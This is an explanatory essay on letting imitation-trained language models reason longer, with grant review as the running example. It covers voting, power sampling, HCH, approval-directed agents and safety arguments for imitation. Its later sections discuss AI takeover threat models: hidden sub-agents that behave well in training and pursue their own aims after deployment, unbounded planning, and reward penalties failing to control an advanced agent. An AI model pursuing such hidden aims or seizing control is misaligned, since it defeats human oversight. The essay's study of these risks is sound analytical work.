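# Giving an Imitation of a Person More Time to Think: Test-Time Compute and Idealised Human Judgement

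## Copying a person and giving the copy time to think

An imitation policy is a model that developers train to predict what a person would do or say, then sample from to get actions or answers. On a question of judgement, it answers roughly as a typical person in its training data would. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A long-standing proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, is to let an imitation policy reason at length before it answers, in the hope that it then judges as the person it imitates would with more time, attention and ability.

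The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona runs a biomedical research programme that receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about one in fifteen at best. Some 200 reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation trained three small language models on the full texts of past proposals and the scores reviewers gave them. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. If all three choose the bottom class, two human reviewers decide whether to drop the proposal. In a trial during the 2022 call, the models flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and the human reviewers kept 30 of those.

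These models take in text and immediately output a class. Suppose the foundation replaced them with a larger language model trained on the same scores, and gave it the same proposal twice. The first time, the model scores the proposal immediately, and the second time it writes several pages on the methods, the likely objections and the possible replies before scoring it. If the two scores differ, the foundation has to choose between them, and the choice depends on why it wanted a copy of its reviewers.

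### How the copying works

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as acquiring a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, by observing and imitating one or more experts. In the simplest setting, each data point pairs a situation with the action the expert took in it. Behavioural cloning, the most direct method, uses these pairs as ordinary training examples for predicting the action from the situation. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count ALVINN among its early successes. ALVINN was a small neural network from 1988 that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

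With text, the situation is everything written so far and the action is the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word). As *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) sets out, the standard training objective of language models is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss. Given n texts of H tokens each, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi\left(a_h^i \mid z^i, a_{1:h-1}^i\right)$$

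where z is the prompt of text i and a_h is its token number h. Each token that a person in fact wrote contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model had given it. A token that the model had rated at 80 per cent costs little, and one that it had rated at 1 per cent costs a great deal.

The best copy therefore reproduces the full spread of people's answers, not only the best ones. If seven in ten reviewers would reject a proposal and the model gives rejection the probability q, its expected score is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. Sampled many times, the ideal copy rejects the proposal seven times in ten. The score doesn't depend on why the seven reviewers rejected it. Perhaps three found a flaw in the design, two dislike the method on principle, and two read too quickly and missed the page that answers their objection. All seven appear in the data simply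 as rejections, so the copy learns to reproduce the effects of haste in the same way as the effects of skill, as regularities in what reviewers do.

Some developers train a model towards a spread of ratings instead of a single rating. For example, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a judge model whose loss moves probability towards a bell curve around the human expert's rating, because the ratings are uncertain. This allows for random errors but doesn't correct for carelessness that most reviewers share.

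Training of this kind shifts a model towards the people in its data. On a ten-point scale, general-purpose language models gave scientific papers average recommendations between 6.9 and 8.1, while *OpenReviewer* (2024), a model trained further on human reviews, averaged 5.4, the same as the human reviewers. The matching average is weak evidence of how well the model judges single papers, and no evidence that the severity was deserved. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that an imitation is not in general designed to outperform its expert, and that flawed experts can pass on their errors. The "la Caixa" Foundation told its reviewers that its models have no criteria of their own and work only by statistical similarity to earlier evaluations, so a proposal may be placed in the bottom class merely for being unusual. Before the trial, the foundation searched its past evaluations for bias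 by gender and geography, among other things, and found no evidence of any. Haste is harder to check for because the database does not record it.

### Ways to spend computation on an answer

The simplest way to give the copy more time to think is a longer chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes before its answer and can read as it continues. Researchers call this sequential scaling. Each new word depends on the words before it, so an objection raised early can change the score given later. *s1* (2025) reports that forcing a model to reason for longer raised its result on AIME24, a set of thirty American school competition problems, from 50 to 57 per cent, or two more problems solved.

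Reasoning before answering can change the spread of an imitation policy's answers only if the copy is imperfect or the prompt takes it beyond what the people it copies did. Suppose that reviewers jot down a few lines before they score, and that a perfect copy does the same. Across all the notes it might write, its scores have the same spread as those of a perfect copy that skips the notes, because both match the same reviewers. If the prompt instead calls for five pages of notes, the model predicts a reviewer who wrote five pages, and such a reviewer may be rare in the data or missing from it. Small errors can also build up over a long sequence. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives the example of a copy of a human driver that slowly drifts off the road.

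A developer can instead use the computation to sample many independent answers, which the literature calls parallel scaling. The developer then returns the most common answer or selects one with a verifier, which is any signal that shows whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker, an answer key or a trained scorer. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), this improves results until the easy problems run out, after which each further problem often takes exponentially more computation. A grant proposal has no answer key, so the developer has to rely on voting. Voting among copies of hasty reviewers removes occasional mistakes but keeps those that most hasty reviewers would make.

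Search combines the two approaches. The model proposes several ways to continue an unfinished line of reasoning, a scoring rule rates them, and the program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) treats tree search as one of four main methods, alongside parallel sampling, correction over several turns and long chains of thought. The result depends heavily on the scoring rule. If a separately trained grader rates the half-finished reviews, it may influence the final verdict as much as the reviewers whom the model copies.

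A model can also call further copies of itself. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) mentions a central model that delegates the production of candidate answers. To judge the proposal, one copy might check the statistics and another the earlier literature, while the original writes the verdict. If there is no limit on these calls, the arrangement approaches HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined process in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can get help in the same way.

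### Fidelity, competence and idealised judgement

Whether any of this computation improves the answer depends on whether the aim is fidelity, competence or idealised judgement. Fidelity is how closely a model's outputs match what the imitated people actually do or say. Competence is how good the outputs are by an outside standard, such as getting the correct answer or winning a game. Idealised judgement is the judgement a person would reach by their own standards if they had more time, attention, information or ability.

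One proposal from the foundation's 2022 trial shows how these can differ. The models flagged it for removal, and two human reviewers agreed. Because the trial ran in parallel with the normal procedure, the proposal went to peer review anyway. The remote reviewers were divided, with some concern that its impact would be too local. It still reached the interview panel, and the foundation funded it.

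A faithful copy of the remote reviewers should predict their mixed scores. If it reasoned for five pages and then firmly recommended funding, it would have become a less faithful copy, even if the reasoning was good.

Judging competence requires a standard independent of the reviewers' opinions, such as what the project went on to produce. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, explain that funders lack such a standard because outcomes count against reasonable ideas that fail for reasons beyond the researchers' control, such as a vaccine with unexpected side effects. Such a standard is possible for narrower questions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) pairs research ideas that address the same benchmark and trains models to predict which idea did better in practice.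 By a standard like that, the right verdict on the Barcelona proposal could be a rejection that the panel would have resisted, or an approval for reasons that no reviewer there would accept.

The idealised judgement of the reviewer who found the project too local is the one they would reach after an afternoon with the proposal and a talk with a specialist. They might see that a local study was the sensible first step towards a wider one, or they might keep the objection with better grounds. Either way, a reviewer who values wide impact would still value it, so a high score from a chain of thought that dropped this concern would not be that reviewer's judgement.

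The panel's decision to fund is weak evidence of what slower judgement would have produced, because the panel had met the applicants and the remote reviewers had not. In the foundation's 2020 call, proposals shifted by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the remote ranking and the panel ranking. Part of that shift must be disagreement between people, which more time would not remove.

We can observe a modest version of the idealised judgement by giving real people more time to think. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans uses "slow judgment" to mean judgement that takes a long time because it involves step-by-step reasoning, experiments or discussion with experts. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford used an app to collect such judgements. Participants estimated quantities (does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg?) and assessed the truth of politicians'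 statements. People do better on both tasks when they have more time to think and research. Slow judgements tend to match the correct answer on factual questions like these, but nobody can check whether they do when the question is how much a research proposal is worth.

Funders and conferences have records of their decisions, so tests of automated reviewing can easily become tests of fidelity to those decisions. *PaperScorer* (2026), a model trained on the final decisions about machine-learning papers instead of on their reviews, predicted the decision correctly for 77 per cent of papers in one of its datasets. This measures fidelity to an institution's decision, which may not match the judgement of any one reviewer. UKRI, the British public research funder, plans a trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. A mismatch will not by itself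 show whether the AI or the people were wrong.

Thelwall and colleagues had six openly available models score 2,267 British grant applications. Human reviewers of the same application barely agreed with one another (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the best model, Gemma 3 27B, agreed with individual reviewers almost as well (0.19). Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, matched the reviewers' average scores consistently less well than Gemma did. However, the margins of error were wide, the models differed in more than their reasoning, and none had been trained on reviewers' verdicts. Even without these problems, the result would be ambiguous because, as Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge, experts can give a proposal too little time. A model that departs from their scores may be judging worse than they do, or it may be closer to what they would have concluded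 with more time.

### Why reasoning models are only partial evidence

A base model, which is trained only to predict text, is the closest a large language model comes to pure imitation. It imitates writers in general, so a developer who wants it to imitate a grant reviewer must prompt it to do so or train it further on reviews.

Today's leading reasoning models have moved further from imitation, because reinforcement learning has shaped their chains of thought by rewarding successful answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a verifier checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to success more likely and the kind that led to failure less likely. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give unit tests for code and known solutions to problems as typical verifiers. *Chronos* (2026) places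 OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's models in this line of work. The method produces long chains of thought with backtracking and search that, as *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* notes, nobody explicitly taught. A model trained this way may also adjust the length of its reasoning to the task's difficulty, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls internal scaling.

Rewarding a model for correct answers does not penalise reasoning that no person would produce. When a model trained this way does better after ten pages of reasoning than after one, it differs from a plain imitation both in reasoning for longer and in using habits that training selected because they work. The improvement is good evidence that written reasoning can help a language model reach answers it could not give at once. It is much weaker evidence that a copy of a person would gain as much from the same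 ten pages, and hardly any evidence that the person would endorse the result. It also comes mainly from fields with verifiers, such as mathematics and programming, which do not include grant review.

Systems built for research assessment often mix training sources and methods. *REMOR* (2025) took human reviews from a machine-learning conference, added a passage of "thinking" written by Claude Sonnet 3.7 before each one, trained a model on the combination and then applied reinforcement learning. The idea-comparison models in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* draw on a recipe that first distils reasoning from a larger model and then refines it against a verifier. Ye and Benton trained graders of research plans to follow an "expert" played by a stronger language model. None of these training sets contains a reviewer's own deliberation,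 which a longer chain of thought is supposed to extend.

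## The judgement the copy is meant to reach

A developer who wants to extend a reviewer's deliberation has to say what the finished deliberation would be. No record of it exists, because the reviewer never had the extra week. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining it in terms of the answers a person gives when they can ask for help, an idea he first posted in 2016.

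### A person who consults copies

Christiano calls his person Hugh and gives him a machine that answers questions. For any question Q, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{HCH}(Q) = \mathrm{Hugh}(Q, \mathrm{HCH})$$

where Hugh(Q, M) is the answer that Hugh writes to Q when he can put questions to M.

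Suppose Hugh reviews grant proposals and has an hour to decide whether one deserves funding. He might ask his machine whether the sample is large enough, whether anyone has done the study before, whether the team can carry it out, what would be lost if it failed, and whether a local study is a sensible first step towards a wider one. A copy of Hugh takes each question, spends an hour on it and may split it into further questions. Each copy has to ask smaller questions than the one it receives. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that if Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the result is an infinite tower of copies that never does any work.

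If each copy asks five questions and the tree stops three levels below the first Hugh, it contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 people. At an hour each, they work almost four working weeks in total. The Hugh at the top still works for only one hour and spends much of it reading five answers.

The copies at the bottom of this small tree have nobody to consult, so their answers, and all the answers above them, depend on Hugh alone. If the tree has no bottom, the equation can have several solutions. Another commenter imagines a "universal answer", a text so persuasive that any Hugh who reads it repeats it. If the machine returned that text to every question, every copy would repeat it and the equation would hold. Christiano accepts that the definition does not single out one solution when the chains of questions never end, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

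He nevertheless called HCH the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems. HCH is appealing because each copy does only what Hugh does in an ordinary hour, which a developer could in principle check against the real Hugh. The definition requires each copy to imitate Hugh faithfully, and the hope is that the answer at the top will be Hugh's idealised judgement.

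### Versions that a developer could train

Nobody can imitate Hugh perfectly, so Christiano defines versions that use systems people could build. For a prediction algorithm P, he defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In training, a real Hugh answers questions with the help of the current model, P learns to predict his answers, and Hugh then uses the improved model to answer more questions. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general than P would if asked to predict the ideal HCH directly, but HCHᴾ is easier to implement.

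He also describes a version for reinforcement learning, max-HCH, in which an algorithm looks for the output that a human would rate highest after consulting max-HCH. In another version, a prediction market forecasts what a human would say after consulting the market.

At best, these systems would be as capable as the predictor, learner or market inside them while still following the person's enlightened judgement. Every answer from HCHᴾ is one of P's own predictions, so HCHᴾ can only draw on abilities that P already has. Christiano guessed that max-HCH would probably be as capable as its underlying learner, but that the other two versions would probably be less capable than the predictor and market they use.

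Christiano was also unsure whether such a system would keep reflecting the person's interests. Suppose Hugh's assistant recommends a proposal with a statistical argument he can't follow. If Hugh ignores the argument out of caution, the system gains nothing from it, but if he accepts it on trust, the verdict may depend more on the assistant's persuasiveness than on what Hugh cares about. Christiano describes this as a tension between capability and reflecting the person's interests, and leaves open whether a prudent human can have both.

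### Many short thinkers or one long one

Even if the copies were perfect, 156 of them working for an hour each might not reach the conclusion that Hugh would reach alone in 156 hours. Researchers have argued about this for years on the forums where Christiano's post appeared.

Those who think the copies could do as well give the example of buying a house. The buyer may have hundreds of cities to choose from, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety and price. With enough time, one person would look at them all in turn. Many copies could instead each check one feature of one neighbourhood and report to a copy who judges the neighbourhood as a whole. Other copies could then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

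A commenter on Christiano's post gives another example, from mathematics. Hugh can't prove a conjecture, but sees that he could if he had lemmas A, B and C. The copy working on A sees that it would follow from three smaller lemmas, and so on down to statements that a copy can prove immediately. Copies in different branches of the tree may prove the same lemma thousands of times, but Hugh still gets his proof.

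The critics compare HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. However large it grows, nobody in it thinks for long, so it can only do work that people can break into short pieces. The claim that difficult questions can be broken up this way is called factored cognition, and the critics see no general reason to believe it. Their best example is learning. One commenter asked Christiano how hard a problem ten levels of people could solve if each had a day and could ask ten questions. A tree of that size contains 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that they could go roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass each other pointers to material. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

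Some defenders reply that they never meant the comparison with long thought literally. They need only the weaker claim that a very large team of non-experts could match an expert. For example, a business owner who can't draft a good contract could do so after a year of studying law, and perhaps an enormous team of copies of the untrained owner could too. This weaker claim is more plausible but less attractive. We tend to assume that a person who has thought for a year still judges by their own standards, and we can't assume the same of a bureaucracy of copies just because it works the same total number of hours.

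The answer probably depends on the kind of question. One copy can decide on another's behalf whether a sample is large enough. How much a study's local scope should count against it is harder to delegate, because a reviewer may change their mind about it only after comparing the proposal over several days with others they remember, whereas Hugh at the top of the tree has an hour and five summaries. The defenders' case is strongest for questions made up of many separate facts, but people most want an idealised judgement on questions of weight and value, where the critics' case is strongest.

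### Rating actions after long thought

Another of Christiano's proposals imagines a single person, Hugh, having more time to think. *Approval directed agents*, first published on Christiano's blog and later copied to Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A developer with a system that answers questions in plain language could simply ask it how good Hugh would call an action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

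Because the real Hugh doesn't spend those hours, he can oversee many agents at once, and the imagined Hugh can take longer over each decision than would ever be worthwhile in practice. The imagined Hugh can also have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

We can read this as imitating an unusual person who deliberates before every action, but an imitation policy samples from what the person would do, while Arthur searches for what the person would rate highest. Arthur can therefore take a good action that Hugh would never have thought of. The same search can also find actions that Hugh would overrate because he misunderstands them, or whose ratings Arthur predicts wrongly. A person choosing among the few options that come to mind is less likely to choose such an action. Christiano proposes that Arthur also choose the steps of his own reasoning by how highly Hugh would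 rate them. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for mistakes in his ratings, so Arthur would not start one.

An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of them has the weaker judgement. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by having Hugh rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. Billions of these small decisions, each made with careful thought, could together produce a player much stronger than Hugh.

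Giving the imagined Hugh more information than Arthur has can also lead Arthur to take bad risks. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. To prevent this, Hugh needs to rate a collapse as a disaster and needless caution as a small fault, or rate the action by what Arthur could know when it chose.

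Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, defends approval-direction but rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training approach Christiano proposed for it. Byrnes compares an approval-directed AI to a man who admires an honest friend. The man won't trick the friend into believing that he is honest too, because the friend he imagines already disapproves of the plan. Likewise, an AI that judged its plans by its supervisor's present standards would reject a plan to manipulate the supervisor.

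Byrnes also describes two problems he can't yet solve. No real supervisor could inspect billions of plans, so the AI has to consult a learned substitute, whose judgements may differ from the real person's. The substitute also has only the person's knowledge, so it can't evaluate a plan in a science the person has never heard of. More time to think might help with this second problem, but only if the substitute can learn the science as the person would.

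### Running copies faster and in greater numbers

Michael Cohen's proposal in *Just Imitate Humans?* is simpler. He would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them text, images and video, and record what they type. He would then train a model to predict their keystrokes and run many copies of it, much faster than people think. Cohen asked whether enough of these copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He imagined them writing code, monitoring computers and managing one another. Unlike Christiano's tree, which has a fixed shape, Cohen's copies could reorganise themselves and move effort to where they needed it, as people in a company do.

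In the discussion under the post, Cohen describes a version that knows when to ask for help. The system keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a probability. Before each action, it works out how much it would expect to learn from seeing what the real people do. If that amount is above a threshold ε, the people choose the action, and otherwise the copy does. Let wᵢ be the probability of candidate policy πᵢ, and let ξ be the average of all the candidates' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The expected gain in information is then

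$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\xi)\;\ge\; w_*\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_*\,\|\,\xi)$$

where π* is the people's true policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative. So whenever the copy acts alone, its predictions differ from the people's true behaviour by less than ε/w*. If the true policy has a probability of one in ten and ε is 0.01, the divergence is below 0.1.

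This guarantees fidelity for one action at a time, and only if the true policy is on the list. Small gaps can still build up over a long run of actions. The real people also can't read everything that a much faster copy has seen, so Cohen suggested that they might review only about the last hundred actions and observations when it was their turn to choose. He withdrew his earlier suggestion that the copies could learn new skills from a textbook, so it is unclear whether they could learn over weeks as people do.

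A commenter objected that a predictor has to model a person's quirks and stray memories as well as their values and strategic reasoning, and that modelling the quirks and memories may waste much of its capacity. Cohen replied that an imperfect copy would probably get the quirks wrong first, since the task and a broadly human approach to it explain most of what people do, and that these errors would be harmless. If he is right, a slightly inaccurate copy might be closer to the idealised judgement than an exact one. But this would be luck, because the recorded keystrokes don't show which habits the people would reject on reflection.

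### The safety case for starting from imitation

Cohen later made a fuller argument that copying people is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitation that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very bad imitation on both counts, and easy to tell apart from a person. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, so it will probably do neither.

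Cohen and Hutter then answer six opposing arguments, most of which describe some part of the model taking over the whole. The argument closest to extended reasoning starts from the fact that good prediction requires deciding what to think about. Whatever decides this has accurate prediction as its goal, and control over humanity would serve almost any goal. They reply that predicting the next action is a very short-term goal. They add that the part deciding what to think about has never affected anything outside the computation it belongs to, so the simplest account of its actions leaves out the outside world. This reply is convincing for a model that makes one prediction and stops, but weaker for one that reasons for days and uses tools along the way, because its choices about what to think about then affect the world.

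In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger argues that a model trained to copy people who plan might learn to plan without human limits. "Achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so a model biased towards simple explanations might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter argue that the training data rule this out, because even people who try very hard don't take over the world to make sure they succeed. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger replied that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits of human planning, and could be dangerous in between. This objection applies to a half-trained copy, so a developer could reduce the risk by not using one.

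Other arguments depend on hidden agents. In one, a part of the network with its own aims might imitate well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue its aims once people use the model. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next training step. They also argue that if its only useful job is to approve the imitation, training will tend to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this last point depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. In another argument, distant intelligent beings broadcast human-like data and plan to insert harmful errors later. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor would give more weight to a simpler explanation of the same data that leaves out the beings.

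The remaining two arguments fail because describing a plan is not the same as carrying it out. A model that simulates human planning might work out which emails would get a factory built, but nothing in the model sends them. If a model treats its output as a story about an AI that conquers the world, it continues the story as a human author would, and human authors don't know how to conquer the world.

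The case is fairly strong for a close copy of an ordinary person. Its opening premise, that no human has ever taken control of humanity, is less useful when the copy reasons for a long time. The premise holds partly because humans are limited, and we have hardly any evidence about what people would do with thousands of fast copies of themselves. One could reply that many such systems would exist and hold each other in check, but that is a claim about how the technology spreads, not about imitation. The case also concerns only extinction, so a copy could be perfectly safe in this sense and still give verdicts that the reviewer would reject.

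The case also does not extend to models that developers train further on rewards. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines the common practice of rewarding a model while penalising it for departing from an imitation of trusted behaviour. It shows that the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the imitation is a predictor that is uncertain about what the trusted person would do.

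### When an idealised judgement is still the person's own

Christiano warns in *Approval directed agents* that very long reflection might change the person, who might stop caring about the real world or decide that they were living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what he would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* notes that a fully formal version would have to define both who the person is and what counts as reflection.

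Philosophers face the same problem in ideal-adviser theories, which explain what is good for someone by what a better-informed version of them would want. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids. Railton starts from Lonnie's own constitution and desires and corrects only his ignorance and mistakes in reasoning, which is why Lonnie still has reason to follow the advice. Railton also asks what the adviser would want for the actual Lonnie in his actual situation, rather than for himself. Hugh needs to do the same when he rates Arthur's decision at the bridge.

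David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be fully informed in the way such theories require. To compare possible lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like to live, but experiencing one life changes how the next one feels. Connie Rosati adds, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that a person who could take in so much might have a very different character, and the actual person may then have no reason to defer to that idealised version. A reviewer who has spent an afternoon with a specialist is clearly still the same reviewer, but a copy that has read every paper in the field and reasoned for the equivalent of a thousand years has a weaker claim to speak for the reviewer.

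David Enoch asks in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies preferring the improved judgement. We trust a good watch over a broken one because there is a correct time for it to show, and more time helps people estimate a blue whale's weight because the whale has a weight. But if a proposal's merit, for this reviewer, is just whatever they would conclude after reflection, there is no independent fact for reflection to get right, and we need another reason to defer to it. The reviewer's own wishes might provide one. Someone who rejected a proposal because they missed a page would usually want to know about the page. This justification works well for corrections the reviewer would welcome now, but less well for a change of outlook they would welcome only after it had happened.

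Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) considers the many ways to idealise a person and how little basis there is for choosing among them. A person could reflect alone or in company, for a week or for centuries, or read the same books in a different order, and these differences may lead to different conclusions. Choosing the best way requires standards, which the idealisation was supposed to supply. Carlsmith concludes that at some point people may have to decide what to value rather than simply discover it.

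The reviewer who thought the Barcelona project too local could think further about it by several routes. One might begin with a specialist who explains why the disease has to be studied where it is common, and another with a history of local studies that led nowhere. A third might divide the question among a tree of copies, each thinking for no more than an hour. The reviewer might find every step on each route reasonable and still reach different verdicts, because the first argument they hear affects which questions seem worth asking next. So "more thinking" does not specify a single verdict for the copy to reach. If several routes led to the same verdict, that would be some reason to trust it. If the routes led to different verdicts, a developer who ran only one would have made part of the reviewer's decision without knowing it.

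In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano suggests going in small steps, with a modest overseer approving a slightly more capable one, who approves the next. He expects the overseer to change along the way but keep the same values. Someone close to the original person then consents to each step, but the original person consents only to the first. A reviewer could approve twenty small changes in turn and reach a verdict they would have rejected on the first day.

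## Mathematical results on thinking longer without a check on the answer

If different routes of reflection lead to different verdicts, a developer could run the copy along many routes and return the most common verdict. This requires more computation but no verifier. Whether it improves the answer depends on how often the copy is right on a single run.

### What a vote corrects

Take a question with a right answer, such as whether a proposal's sample is large enough. Suppose the copy answers it correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent from one sample to the next. The chance that a majority of 11 samples is right is

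$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}p^k(1-p)^{11-k}$$

If each independent sample is right with probability p = 0.6, a majority of 11 samples is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. At p = 0.4, these figures fall to about 25 per cent and 2 per cent. Voting makes the copy more likely to give whichever answer it already prefers, so it removes random errors but strengthens any bias that most of the samples share.

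An average accuracy of 60 per cent therefore does not guarantee that voting will help. Suppose the copy is right 80 per cent of the time on six questions in ten, and 30 per cent of the time on the other four. Its average is 60 per cent, and a majority vote over 11 answers raises that to about 62. A very large vote brings it back to 60, because the majority is almost certain to be right on the first six questions and wrong on the other four.

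*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measures how often voting does harm by comparing a vote of 64 samples with a single sample. For small language models, the vote lowered accuracy on most problems in a benchmark of hard science questions. The researchers registered the expected rate in advance and confirmed it on 151 problems they had set aside. They also tried two ways of deciding which problems to vote on from only a few samples, but neither prevented the harm. Small models on hard questions are close to the worst case for voting, because their most common answer is so often wrong.

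Voting also makes the imitation less faithful. Where a perfect copy would reject a proposal seven times in ten, a majority of 11 copies rejects it 92 per cent of the time. A funder who only needs a decision may not mind, but one who wants to know how far its reviewers would disagree loses that information.

### Sharpening whole chains of thought

A developer can apply the same idea to complete chains of thought instead of final answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this without a verifier or any further training. If p(x) is the probability that a model gives to a complete text x, they aim to sample from

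$$p_\alpha(x)=\frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^\alpha}$$

with α = 4. A text that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. Researchers call this power sampling, one form of sharpening.

Power sampling can favour the opposite outcome to a vote. Suppose a copy of a reviewer has four chains of thought about a proposal. One focuses on the local scope and ends in rejection, with probability 0.4. The other three reach approval by different arguments, with probability 0.2 each. A vote favours approval by 60 to 40. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 gives rejection a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and approval a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048, so the sharpened copy rejects the proposal 84 per cent of the time.

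Low-temperature sampling is more common and uses less compute. It applies the exponent to the probability of each next word separately. If the reviewer's first word already commits them to a verdict, approval gets a weight of 0.6⁴ and rejection 0.4⁴, so the copy approves the proposal 84 per cent of the time. Karan and Du see it as an advantage that power sampling favours one strong continuation over several weak ones. In mathematics it may be, because a wrong step often leaves only poor ways to continue. It is less clear why one popular argument about a grant proposal should outweigh three rarer ones that agree with each other.

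Nobody can compute the sum in the formula, which runs over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. If x is the old version and x′ the new one, the program keeps the new one with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

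where q(x′ | x) is the chance that a rewrite of x produces x′. After ten rewrites it moves on to the next block. On competition mathematics this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as writing one answer. The answers themselves grow only from 600 to 679 tokens on average, so most of the extra computation goes into choosing a chain and very little into lengthening it.

Power sampling raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0, which is most of that gain, and reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, power sampling scored 57.3 per cent and reinforcement learning scored 53.7. The largest reported lead over reinforcement learning, 60 points on HumanEval, came from a model whose score reinforcement learning had lowered.

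Karan and Du also suggest that power sampling could work where no verifier exists. Their evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies to 805 everyday requests with its own. Power sampling scored between 1.3 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary sampling, though low-temperature sampling did slightly better than power sampling on one of the three models. GPT-4 Turbo therefore rated the sharpened replies a little higher, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they are closer to what any person would say on reflection.

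Follow-up papers in 2026 first made Karan and Du's method faster and then questioned why it works. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the rewriting with a population of candidate texts, which the program reweights and copies as they grow. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates how promising each continuation is by sampling a little way ahead. It reports 70.8 per cent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6 for the original method and 65.0 for Best-of-N, which writes N answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

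*Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) finds instead that Best-of-N beats Karan and Du's method on the same benchmark. The studies may disagree because they select the best answer differently. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) got 62.6 per cent by selecting for total probability, 67.2 by selecting for average probability per token, and 70.0 by selecting the most likely partial texts every 64 tokens. The population method scored 70.6.

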